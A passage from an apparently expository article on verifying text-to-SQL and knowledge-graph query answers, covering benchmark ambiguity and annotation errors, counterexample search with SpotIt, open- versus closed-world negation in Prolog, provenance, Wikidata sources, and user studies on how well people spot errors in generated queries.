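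Graphs can make ambiguity worse by offering several relations that almost fit. *AmbiGraph-Eval* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the best evaluated restaurant?" for a graph with separate ratings for food and service. The paper tests nine models, all now old, on 560 questions, 336 of them ambiguous. When a question had several readings, a model had to write a query for each one, and together the queries had to return every accepted answer and no others. GPT-4o did best, with 76.79%, and the smallest model scored 20.36%. These scores include clear questions as well as ambiguous ones, and they depend on writing correct Cypher as well as noticing ambiguity, so they don't measure how often a model would notice that a question was unclear.

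People's own requests may be much less precise than benchmark questions. Hazoom, Malik and Bogin (2021), in *Text-to-SQL in the Wild*, collected queries that Stack Exchange users had written and saved, along with their titles and descriptions. In 87 of 100 sampled queries, the accompanying text left out some detail of the query or expressed it ambiguously, compared with 14 of 100 from Spider and 15 of 100 from ATIS, an older benchmark. "Top users", for example, could mean those with the highest reputation or those who had written the most answers. The figure of 87 would probably be lower for questions to a language model, because these users were labelling queries they had written themselves and had less need to explain every detail.

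When a question is ambiguous, a query has one advantage over free text because it shows which reading the model chose. A model can write "the best-rated restaurant is Luigi's" without saying which rating it means, but a query has to name one, such as `food_rating`. A reader who sees that name may still not realise that the graph also has a `service_rating`.

### Searching for data that separates two queries

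Tests on random databases can miss errors that appear only under unusual conditions. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) developed SpotIt, a tool that searches directly for data on which a generated query and its reference query return different results.

SpotIt starts with a tiny database whose values are all unknown. For the film question, this could be a single film with writer w, release year y and director d. The tool turns each query into a logical condition on those unknowns, then adds the requirement that the results differ:

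```
The correct query returns d    if  w = ana and y > 2010
The shorter query returns d    if  w = ana
The results differ             if  w = ana and y <= 2010
```

A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, might then choose w = ana and y = 2010. This gives an example, a film by Ana from 2010, for which the correct query returns nothing and the shorter one returns the director. SpotIt runs both queries on the example to confirm that the results differ. If the solver finds no solution with one row per table, SpotIt tries two, and continues up to five. If it still finds none, the two queries return the same results on every database up to that size, but they could differ on a larger one. In practice, allowing more than three rows per table revealed few additional differences.

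Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten SQL systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a benchmark with databases from fields such as healthcare and finance. BIRD's official test runs each query on one database. For each query that passed, SpotIt searched for another database on which the query and BIRD's reference query return different results. The researchers also used each database it found to test the other systems' queries.

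Measured accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. CSC-SQL 32B dropped from first place to fourth, and its accuracy fell from 71.32% to 57.82%. SpotIt had found a difference for 207 of CSC-SQL 32B's queries, nearly a fifth of those that had passed. SpotIt could not analyse about 3–6% of the queries that passed, so it may have missed some differences.

Only some of the 207 queries misstated the question. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 and found that the generated query was mainly at fault in 26% of cases. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the reference query was wrong in the rest. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 queries were real errors that the official test had missed. That is 3.5% of all the questions, well below the 13.5-point fall.

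One faulty reference query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. It should have excluded two normal results, written `-` and `+-`, but because of a logic error it excluded only the first. On BIRD's database, it still returned the same date of birth as the generated query, which was correct. Another question was how many male patients had a certain diagnosis and did not stay in hospital. The reference query counted examinations, so it would count a patient with two examinations twice, whereas the generated query counted each patient once. Klopfenstein and colleagues call this question ambiguous, since a hospital might want to measure its workload, but the wording "how many male patients" seems to fit the generated query better.

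Another objection is that SpotIt's examples can be unrealistic, such as a district whose name is a ten-digit number. In *SpotIt+*, Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) therefore restricted the search to data resembling the original database. Their software recorded patterns such as which values appeared in a column and whether one number was always larger than another. A language model then judged which patterns would hold for new data. Even with these restrictions, accuracy on the same ten systems' queries still fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points. CSC-SQL 32B scored 63.43% with the restrictions and 60.10% without them in the same study.

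The restrictions can also be too strict. One BIRD question was about districts where the average income was more than 8,000 but no more than 9,000. The generated query was correct, but the reference query also included incomes of exactly 8,000. The lowest income in BIRD's database was 8,110, so both queries returned the same results. If SpotIt+ had treated 8,110 as the lowest possible income, it could not have found the difference. The language model relaxed this limit, and SpotIt+ found an example with an income of 8,000.

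These percentages are for SQL, and the rates for knowledge graphs may be quite different. The problem is the same, though, since the two film queries agree on the original graph for the same reason.

### Mistakes in the reference

A reference query is also one person's reading of a question. Its author may have misunderstood the question or the data, or chosen one of several reasonable readings without noticing the others. A generated query that returns different results is therefore not necessarily wrong.

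*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports problems in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries in a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent flagged possible errors, and SQL experts checked each one and looked for more. The problems include ambiguous questions as well as definite mistakes. One BIRD question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 had a reference query that also counted kindergarten.

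To see whether this affected the rankings, the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. They changed 48 of the questions, and in six cases they added data to stop wrong queries from passing. CHESS, which had ranked seventh, rose from 62% to 81% and tied for first place. Several of its queries had been marked wrong because they correctly removed duplicates before counting and the reference queries did not. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had originally received credit only because it made the same mistake as the reference query.

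Knowledge-graph benchmarks have similar flaws. *GGC* reports that 43 of 513 reference queries for the scientific questions could not run in the researchers' set-up. In PathQuestion, a benchmark based on Freebase, the problem is sometimes the question's wording. The benchmark's makers used templates with synonyms to turn paths from the graph into questions. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, describe one about "the sex of claudius's husband". The recorded path goes from Claudius to his spouse, Aelia Paetina, and then to her gender, female, but a template had changed "spouse" to "husband". A query that follows the path will return "female" and get full credit, while one that looks for a male spouse, as the question requires, will return nothing and fail.

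A larger version of the benchmark instead has wording that is too vague. It uses 111 phrases for 125 relations, and "genre" alone can refer to five of them, including separate ones for books, films and albums. The accepted answers in 33% of its records also include the item named in the question, so a query that returned only that item would pass if the scoring required just one accepted answer.

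Hernandez and colleagues used a language model to look for wording problems, and they do not treat its counts as error rates. But anyone can check the question about Claudius against its recorded path. Hernandez and colleagues also warn that following a recorded path does not guarantee a correct answer to the question as written.

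## Does the graph support the result?

Even if the query about Ana's films uses the correct relations, identifies the correct Ana and includes every condition in the question, running it proves only that D = ben satisfies `written_by(F, ana), directed_by(F, D)` in the version of the graph that the program searched.

A query result supports a claim about the world only if the stored facts were correct and still current when the user asked. The relations must also mean what their names suggest, so that `directed_by` doesn't include producers. For many questions, the graph must contain every fact that would change the answer. This condition is the hardest to check because there is no record of a missing fact to inspect.

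### How a missing fact becomes an answer

Prolog's operator for "not" is `\+`. SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of the language, defines it as true if the statement after it cannot be proven. To evaluate `\+ directed_by(birch, ben)`, Prolog tries to prove that Ben directed *Birch*, and the negation succeeds if that attempt fails. This method is called negation as failure, and Prolog uses it to apply the closed-world assumption inside a query.

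Here is a query for the films of Ana's that Ben did not direct:

```
written_by(F, ana), \+ directed_by(F, ben).
```

On the original nine facts, Prolog tries *Alder*, finds that Ben directed it, and moves on. The same happens with *Birch*. There are no more films by Ana, so Prolog correctly prints "false", meaning that it found no such film.

If nobody had entered `directed_by(birch, ben)`, *Alder* would still drop out. For *Birch*, Prolog would search for the fact that Ben directed it, find no match, and return `F = birch`. The user would get this definite but wrong answer, when the graph supports only the reply that it doesn't record who directed *Birch*.

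The manual for Quintus Prolog warns about this in SICS's *"is-not-provable" vs. "is-not-true"*. It gives two conditions for using `\+` as ordinary negation. One is that the program must have complete information about the relation. The other is that every variable in the negated part should already have a value. The film query meets the second condition only because `written_by` comes first. With the order reversed, it would be:

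```
\+ directed_by(F, ben), written_by(F, ana).
```

F has no value when Prolog reaches the negation, so Prolog checks whether Ben directed any film. He directed *Alder*, so the query fails before it gets to Ana. The query would fail even if Dee had directed *Birch*. Quintus has a `not` operation that warns about this mistake, but no software can detect from the stored facts alone whether a fact is missing.

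### Open and closed worlds

The closed-world assumption is reasonable when the people who maintain the data enter everything. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company database that lists every employee. The assumption also saves work. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section on artint.info, describes an electrical system where the user lists only the switches that are up, and the program infers that the rest are down.

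Public graphs rarely have such complete data, so the usual convention for web data is the open-world assumption, which treats an absent fact as unknown. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) illustrates the difference with a graph that has no link between Leonard Nimoy and *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing link means he did not star in it, whereas the open-world assumption allows that he may have. The open-world assumption makes sense for film data, which sometimes lists only the main actors.

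Darari, Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*, point out that RDF data is usually read as open-world, while SPARQL treats the data as complete. They consider every graph that contains the stored facts and possibly others. An answer is certain if the query returns it on all of these graphs, and possible if the query returns it on at least one.

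Ben is a certain answer to "Who directed the films Ana wrote?", because adding facts to the graph cannot invalidate the ones that led to him. If the graph is missing the fact that names *Birch*'s director, *Birch* is only a possible answer to "Which of Ana's films did Ben not direct?", because adding that fact would remove it from the results. Without some guarantee that the graph is complete, a query with negation has no certain answers.

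A strict open-world reading would be of little use, though. Razniewski and colleagues observe that it makes answering "no" impossible. A system asked whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen would have to answer "unknown", however thorough its data on her.

### Empty results, counts, "only" and "never"

Deleting one fact from the film graph affects some questions much more than others:

| Question | All nine facts | *Birch*'s director missing |
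|---|---|---|
| Who directed the films Ana wrote? | Ben | Ben |
| Which of Ana's films did Ben not direct? | None | *Birch* |
| Who directed *Birch*? | Ben | No result |
| How many of Ana's films did Ben direct? | 2 | 1 |
| Was *Alder* the only film Ben directed? | No | Yes |
| Is it true that Ben never directed a film before 2010? | No | Yes |

The first answer still holds because the facts about *Alder* are enough to support it. But the graph shows only that Ben is an answer, not that he is the only one. The other answers depend on a fact that is no longer in the graph.

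An empty result at least gives the user a reason to wonder. *Birch* might have no director, or the graph might be missing the director's name, and an ordinary query returns the same empty result in both cases. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) discusses proposals for storing negative facts so that programs can tell the two cases apart. For example, a graph could store the fact that Ben did not direct *Cedar*. But the number of true negative statements is practically unlimited, so nobody could store more than a few notable ones.

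Errors in counts are harder to notice, since a wrong number looks just like a right one. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many US universities have physics departments. Questions about the most or the latest have the same problem. A query for the astronomer who discovered the most planets may return the wrong person if the graph omits Geoffrey Marcy.

### Marking the parts that are complete

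A graph's owner can deal with some of these cases by adding completeness statements, which specify the parts of the data that have no gaps. Darari and colleagues prove which statements a query needs. For the question about films that Ben did not direct, every film the query returns is a certain answer if the owner guarantees that the graph records all of Ana's films that Ben directed. If the owner also guarantees that the graph has all of Ana's films, the query cannot have missed any answers. The proof assumes that all the stored facts are correct, and somebody has to keep the guarantees up to date.

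In another of their examples, a source lists every Oscar winner but has incomplete information about tattoos. A query for people with a tattoo and no Oscar returns only certain answers, though it probably misses some people. But if the query is for Oscar winners without tattoos, none of the answers is certain.

Sometimes the owner knows only how many facts there should be. That is enough to calculate recall, the share of the true facts that the graph contains:

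recall = facts in the graph / facts in the world

Razniewski and colleagues' sample graph lists two awards for Marie Curie. If she received 37, the graph's recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%.

Without such information, a program can assume that if the graph has at least one value for a relation, it has them all. This rule of thumb is called the partial completeness assumption. It works well on the damaged film graph, where *Birch* has no recorded director, so the program would draw no conclusion about whether Ben directed it. But if Ben and Dee had directed *Birch* together and the graph listed only Dee, the program would wrongly conclude that Ben hadn't. Razniewski and colleagues report tests on Wikidata and another public graph, YAGO, in which combining several such signals predicted completeness with F1 scores of 90–100% for every relation tested except spouses, nine of the ten.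 Some of the nine were easy because most people have only one value, such as a birthplace.

A system could also try to add the missing fact. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) compares having a language model supply the fact from memory with retrieving text that supports it. It finds a sharp difference between how correct the added facts are and how verifiable they are. A model that added `directed_by(birch, ben)` from memory would be right, but an auditor would have no source to check.

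Developers can test how their systems handle missing facts by deleting some from the graph. *MissDiag* (2026) deletes facts in several ways, such as at random or next to the answer, and compares each system's answers with those it gives on the complete graph.

### Tracing an answer back to its facts

When the facts are present, provenance lets a reader inspect them. A simple list of the facts behind "Ben" has four entries, but a derivation also shows how they fit together. Label them like this:

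```
w1 = written_by(alder, ana)     d1 = directed_by(alder, ben)
w2 = written_by(birch, ana)     d2 = directed_by(birch, ben)
```

One route to Ben uses w1 and d1, and the other uses w2 and d2, so the full derivation is:

ben = (w1 · d1) + (w2 · d2)

The dot joins facts that must all be true for a route to work, and the plus sign separates alternative routes. If d2 is false, w1 · d1 still supports Ben. If w1 and d2 are both false, neither route works, even though half of the facts are true.

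The query shows what kinds of fact the program looked for, and the derivation lists the particular facts it found. A reader who doubts the answer can look up the credits for *Alder* and *Birch* without understanding the query. Provenance helps much less with negation. When Prolog wrongly returned *Birch* as a film Ben did not direct, the derivation consisted of w2 and a failed search for d2. The reader can check w2, which is true, but can't look up d2 because it is missing from the graph.

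*Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (Deutch, Frost and Gilad, 2020) turns derivations into sentences. Its system, NLProv, tracks which words in the question produced which parts of the query, then puts the matching values back into the question's wording. When asked for the organisations of authors who published in database conferences after 2005, it doesn't just return "TAU" (Tel Aviv University). It answers that TAU is the organisation of Tova M., who published a paper, given by title, in the SIGMOD conference in 2014. If the system had wrongly applied "after 2005" to the year the conference began, a bare list of organisations would hide the mistake, but these details might expose it.

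Real answers can have thousands of derivations, so NLProv can also summarise them, in this case as 43 authors with 170 papers at 31 conferences. On average, 22 non-experts rated the explanations above 4.5 out of 5 for each of relevance, clarity and detail. They rated the summaries as slightly more detailed than the full versions, even though the full versions contain more details, so their ratings seem to reflect how easy the text was to read. The study did not test whether they could find errors. NLProv also doesn't support counts, where missing data is especially hard to notice. A complete derivation of a count would list every item counted, which could be too many to read.

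When an expected answer is missing, database researchers use "why-not" provenance to identify the condition that excluded it. Deutch and colleagues describe a database that dates TAU's papers to 2004 instead of 2014. TAU is missing from the results, and the system highlights "after 2005" in the question as the reason. A user who expected to see TAU then knows to check the dates.

*SPARTA* (2026) uses why-not provenance to repair queries that return nothing. In one example, a query returned nothing because it required a salary above 800,000, so the repair lowered the threshold to 600,000. This is harmless in SPARTA, which generates queries for a benchmark, but a system that changed a user's query this way would answer a different question from the one the user asked.

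### Sources and dates in Wikidata

A derivation ends at the stored facts, but a reader may also want to know where those facts came from and when they were true. Wikidata editors can attach both to a statement. They add dates and other details through qualifiers, which are extra property-value pairs. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) gives the example of George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, with qualifiers for its start in 1960 and its end in 1965. About 20% of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements had qualifiers in January 2025.

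Some qualifiers only add information, but others limit when or where a statement holds. A query that ignores the end date would return Dewhurst as Scott's wife without any sign that the marriage had ended. This mistake is easy to make. Wikidata ranks statements as preferred, normal or deprecated, with the last reserved for known errors. According to a developers' page on Wikimedia Phabricator, "truthy" values come from the best-ranked statements but leave out their qualifiers and references. These values are simpler to query and exclude known errors, but an auditor would need the missing dates and sources.

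References matter all the more because Wikidata allows contradictory statements as long as each has a source. Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, describe Wikidata as a secondary source, where the debate shifts from whether a statement is true to whether its source is reliable. Wikidata stores each reference as a separate item that several statements can share. For example, the painter Diego Velázquez's dates of birth and death share one reference to a Spanish biographical dictionary. A system could follow these links and show the source next to the answer.

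Amaral and colleagues found Wikidata's references mostly relevant, authoritative and easy to access. But they assessed only statements that had references, and they describe enforcement of its sourcing rules as patchy. About 60% of references had a direct web address. The rest included links to the Wikimedia pages from which someone had imported a fact. *SQuIREL* (2026), which measures how well documented Wikidata's items are, does not count these imports because they violate Wikidata's referencing policy. An auditor who finds a reference should therefore check what it is.

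### Two sites or 213

True facts with good sources can still produce a badly wrong answer. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a user who asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2, but the correct number is 213. The count is wrong because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years earlier, and the state now appears only as a prefix in each site's identifier.

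This illustrative case is based on a pattern the researchers have met in practice, and it involves a database table. A knowledge graph could fail in the same way if its maintainers stopped using one relation and began recording the information elsewhere. The query looks sensible and runs without an error. Provenance would lead to two sites that do hold the chemical, so a reader who checked both would probably trust the wrong answer more. The partial completeness assumption would stop the program from ruling out the sites with no location, but it would not show that 211 of them belonged in the count.

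A query on the prefix would have worked, so whether the fault is in the query or the data is partly a matter of definition. Either way, the person checking needs to know how the organisation records locations. A count of rows with an empty location column would also have helped, but neither the query nor its result includes one.

### What a perfect score on MetaQA measures

Incomplete and outdated data also affect the benchmarks that researchers use to test these systems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 knowledge-graph benchmarks. Two annotators reviewed each item independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. On average, only 57% of the recorded answers were factually correct. These are the results for five of the datasets:

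| Dataset | Questions checked | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% |
| Complex WebQuestions | 300 | 49% |
| QALD-9-plus | 60 | 63% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20% |

For MetaQA, the paper's text gives 25% and its table gives 20%. The rate is very low either way, but 60 questions are too few to show which figure is closer to the true rate, since a result of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 32%.

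Some answers were wrong from the start, such as WebQSP's answer of "2005" to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others had become outdated, such as the answer that Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, is the president of Peru. Still others were incomplete, such as MetaQA's list of 18 release years for films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby*, Roman Polanski, which leaves out his 2023 film.

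The same list includes 1948, when Polanski was a teenager. Presumably the graph treats films with the same title as one item, since Orson Welles released a *Macbeth* in 1948 and Polanski released one in 1971. A derivation would make the mistake much easier to find, because it would show which film the year came from.

The 100% that Madani and colleagues reported on MetaQA measures agreement with these recorded answers, not whether their system's answers were true. The audit doesn't show that 80% of those answers were false, though, because their measure checked one answer per question, and one year picked from an incomplete list may well be right. Even given the audit, every query may have been a perfect translation. MetaQA's answers come from paths through its own graph, so a correct query over that graph will return 1948 and omit 2023, just as the recorded answer does. A perfect score is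 therefore no evidence that the data support the result, because the system and the answer key share the same errors.

Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, shows that better data can help. A language model wrote questions, answers and SPARQL queries from a recent copy of Wikidata, and software kept only the questions whose queries returned the model's answers. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 passed, and the researchers judged 289 of a random sample of 300 to be correct. The other 11 had also passed the software's check, which confirmed only that the answers matched Wikidata.

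## Can a reader find the mistake?

The fifth premise is that a reader can tell when one of the other four fails. Suppose a user asks "Who directed the films Ana wrote after 2010?" and the system shows the query without the date beside its answer:

```
written_by(F, ana), directed_by(F, D).
```

Every user can see the query, and some can understand it well enough to explain that it looks for the directors of all Ana's films. Fewer will audit it, which requires noticing that the query leaves out the date in the question.

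To measure how well people audit answers, researchers have to show them a mixture of right and wrong answers and record both the catch rate (the share of wrong answers they flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers they flag by mistake). The catch rate alone isn't enough, because a reader who rejected everything would catch every error. It also helps to ask where the error is, because a reader who names the right step probably didn't guess. Ratings of clarity or trust are much easier to collect, but they don't measure whether readers can find mistakes.

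### Six ways to lay out the same reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) ran a test of this kind with 50 people from university classes. GPT-5 answered maths, logic and general-knowledge questions in six formats, all in ordinary language. The researchers kept only the questions it got right in every format, then planted one error in some of the solutions. For the error-finding task, each participant saw one question in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

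These are the results for plain chain of thought and the three most structured formats. "Flagged" includes people who said they couldn't tell whether there was an error.

| Format | Wrong solutions flagged | Right solutions flagged | Found the faulty step, of those who named one | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 22% |
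| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 22% |
| A general template, then the solution | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 14% |

Of the six formats, plain chain of thought had the lowest false-alarm rate and the highest rate of finding the faulty step. But people noticed errors least often with it, though those differences were tiny.

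The false-alarm rates would matter a lot, because most answers from a good system are right. If 10 answers in 100 were wrong, a reader checking plain chain of thought would, at these rates, flag about nine wrong answers and seven right ones. A reader checking the series of smaller questions would flag about nine wrong answers and 19 right ones, so two-thirds of the flags would be mistaken.

But those two false-alarm rates differ by only three responses, which could easily be chance. The gap in finding the faulty step is harder to attribute to chance, at least between plain chain of thought and the two formats that people found hardest. Even so, the planted errors differed between formats, so some may have been easier to find. The high catch rates may also be partly due to the study design, because a participant who had already seen a correct version of the same solution would know what the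 answer should be.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. They most often chose the smaller questions as the best format both for locating errors and for evaluating a solution critically, but that format had the highest false-alarm rate. The plan, the most popular format overall, had the second highest.

### Static text and interactive formats

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, seem to have found the opposite, with ordinary chain of thought doing worst. They had 125 undergraduates each check ten solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K. Each student saw only one format, and nine of the ten solutions contained an error.

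One of the four formats was ordinary text. Interactive text added a colour for each quantity, buttons that revealed one step at a time, and a side panel with the problem and a summary of its numbers. The program format showed the solution as simple code that the student could step through, next to the current value of each variable. The graph format was a diagram with quantities as points and calculations as arrows, so it was not a knowledge graph.

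| Format | Judged right or wrong correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text. The interactive formats did not differ significantly in how accurately readers judged solutions, and no two formats differed significantly in how long readers took.

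The first column of results is a weak measure. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A format that only made students more suspicious would also have raised the score, and because each student saw just one correct solution, the test provides little evidence about false alarms. Finding the faulty step is a more informative measure, because a student can't tell which step is wrong from suspicion alone.

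On that measure, switching from ordinary to interactive text added 13.2 percentage points, although the reasoning was still in sentences. Switching from interactive text to a program added only 0.8 points, and switching to a graph added 5.9. So most of the improvement came with the extra features, not with the change from prose to code. This also helps reconcile the two studies, because Lim and colleagues compared layouts of static text without summary panels or colour-coding.

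Interactivity may not be what helped the students. Zhou and colleagues introduced the buttons together with a summary and consistent colours, which would also work on paper, and they had no static versions of the program or graph for comparison. Students plausibly benefited from anything that made it easier to compare a step with the original problem, but the experiment can't show which feature did that.

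The program format is the closest of these to a Prolog query, but it has the advantage of showing every variable's value as the calculation proceeds. The film query alone doesn't show that F was first *Alder* and then *Birch*. A derivation would, and Zhou and colleagues' results give some reason to include one. Their students also had everything they needed in the problem, whereas someone checking a query may have to find out what a relation such as `genre` covers.

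### When the error is something missing

The query at the start of this section is wrong because it leaves something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) give good evidence in *Critical or Compliant?* that people find omissions especially hard to spot in free text. They showed each of 800 online workers one moral judgement about a picture and a short description, along with a model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

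| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Step removed | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people still reported an error. Removing a step raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points, while the other two flaws raised it by more than 50. A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction because there is no sentence to object to. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to state, in which case the figure for omissions is too low.

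People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Trust was mostly associated with agreeing with the verdict, and people who agreed were also less likely to report an error. This suggests that users may miss spurious queries, which misstate the question but may still return the answer the user expected.

People also reported fewer errors when the wording was confident (40.5% of the time) than when it was neutral (47.0%), across all the reasoning, sound and flawed. A query has no tone, so readers can't be reassured by confident wording. But they also can't tell from `directed_by(F, D)` whether the model was sure of the relation or guessing.

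These were moral judgements in prose, where readers may reasonably disagree about which steps are necessary. A query gives readers a more definite way to check for omissions, because they can look for the part of the query that matches each phrase of the question. Here, "directed" matches `directed_by`, "Ana wrote" matches `written_by(F, ana)`, and "after 2010" matches nothing. This should make a missing condition easier to find than a missing moral premise, provided that readers actually check each phrase.

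### Analysts checking generated SQL

The most relevant experiments on queries use SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who already knew SQL. Half wrote their queries by hand. The other half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could read, edit or regenerate before running it. Everyone answered the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark, with hints that named the columns to use.

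People with the tool took 31% less time per question than those who wrote their own queries, but they got 46% of the answers right (55 of 120), compared with 64% (77 of 120). With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse with the tool to 2 points better. For one participant, the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the tool group got 50% right. Because the tool was faster, the two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour (4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without).

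The analysts evidently let many wrong queries through. The tool didn't log the model's first query, so it is unknown how often that query was wrong or how often an analyst fixed it. A final score of 46% could mean that the model was usually wrong and the analysts corrected many of its mistakes, or that it was right about half the time and they corrected almost none.

Many of the wrong answers showed no sign of error because the query ran normally and returned a believable result. This was true of 34 of the 65 wrong answers from people with the tool, and 26 of the 43 from people who wrote the SQL by hand.

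One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query containing the pattern `'%Adam%'`, which matches any name containing "Adam". The query therefore counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21. Anyone who knows SQL would understand the percent signs if asked about them, but these four people missed the error with the pattern on the screen, so understanding a query is not enough to detect its mistakes.

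Ipeirotis and Zheng also had usable recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud. People using the tool got 57% of tasks right when they said something positive while working and 38% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who wrote their own SQL, the figures were 65% and 67%. So an analyst's satisfaction was not a reliable sign of a correct answer in either group. Confusion was more informative. People using the tool got 31% of tasks right when they sounded confused and 67% when they didn't.

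GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably raise the 46%. But better queries don't make the remaining mistakes easier to see.

### Tools for repairing a query

If reading SQL is the difficulty, a tool that explains or illustrates the query should help. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested three such tools with 26 people: nine novices, ten with some knowledge of SQL, and seven experienced users. Every query they were asked to fix was a real mistake by a SQL model.

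One tool, DIY, split the query into shorter ones, explained each in ordinary language and showed its result on sample data. Another, SQLVis, drew the query as a diagram. The third, MISP, was a chatbot that asked about parts of the query and tried to correct it. In a fourth condition, people edited the SQL without help.

| Condition | Queries repaired correctly |
|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% |
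| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% |
| Chatbot (MISP) | 53% |

The differences were not significant (p = 0.82). Query difficulty mattered far more. Average success fell from 73% on easy queries to 30% on hard ones.

The comparison may understate what the tools can do. When people had a tool but didn't use it, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. People may have ignored the tools mostly when the error was obvious, which would have added easy successes to the direct-editing score. Repairing a query also takes more skill than spotting its error. A novice who noticed a wrong column but couldn't write the correction would have counted as a failure. Because every query was wrong, the results don't show how often people would mistake a correct query for a wrong one.

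Most participants thought the step-by-step explanations were good for identifying the faulty part, but half thought they were no use for repairing it. One said that an empty result from a shorter query had alerted them to a problem. Prolog users could do the same by running the first condition of a query on its own and seeing which films it finds.

SQLucid, a later system, had much better results. It explains the query, highlights the links between the question and the SQL, and lets people edit the query through the explanation. In a study of 30 people that Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise, participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. The study compared SQLucid with other tools, not with direct editing, so it conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to. The highlighted links may have helped by letting readers check the query phrase by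 phrase, as they need to do to find an omission. Completing a task meant repairing the query, so the 85% doesn't measure how often people spotted the mistake.

Participants' confidence averaged 6.4 out of 7 with SQLucid, 5.3 with DIY and 3.8 with MISP. Confidence and accuracy rose together across these tools, unlike in the studies where people preferred formats that helped them less. These averages for each tool don't show whether individual participants were less confident in the answers they got wrong.

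### Debugging with a model's help

A reader can also ask another language model about the query. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people (eight beginners, four intermediate and four advanced) debug SQL queries that even database experts would find difficult. Participants had up to 20 minutes for each query. They could use ChatGPT and a search engine on three of their four tasks, and only the search engine on the other.

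| | With ChatGPT and search | With search only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 43 | 16 |
| Tasks finished | 32 | 5 |
| Finished tasks with a correct repair | 23 | 1 |

Counting every attempt, people repaired 53% of the queries with the model and 6% without it. Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because each person had only one task without the model, but the difference is very large. People working without the model rarely repaired a complicated query within 20 minutes, even though they knew it contained a mistake.

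Repairs made with the model's help still needed checking, since nine of the 32 that people finished were wrong. Participants also answered questions about what they had been working on, and only 17 of 28 answers were correct. For tasks with the model, 14 of 24 answers were correct, a lower rate than for the repairs, so some people had probably submitted a correct query that they didn't fully understand.

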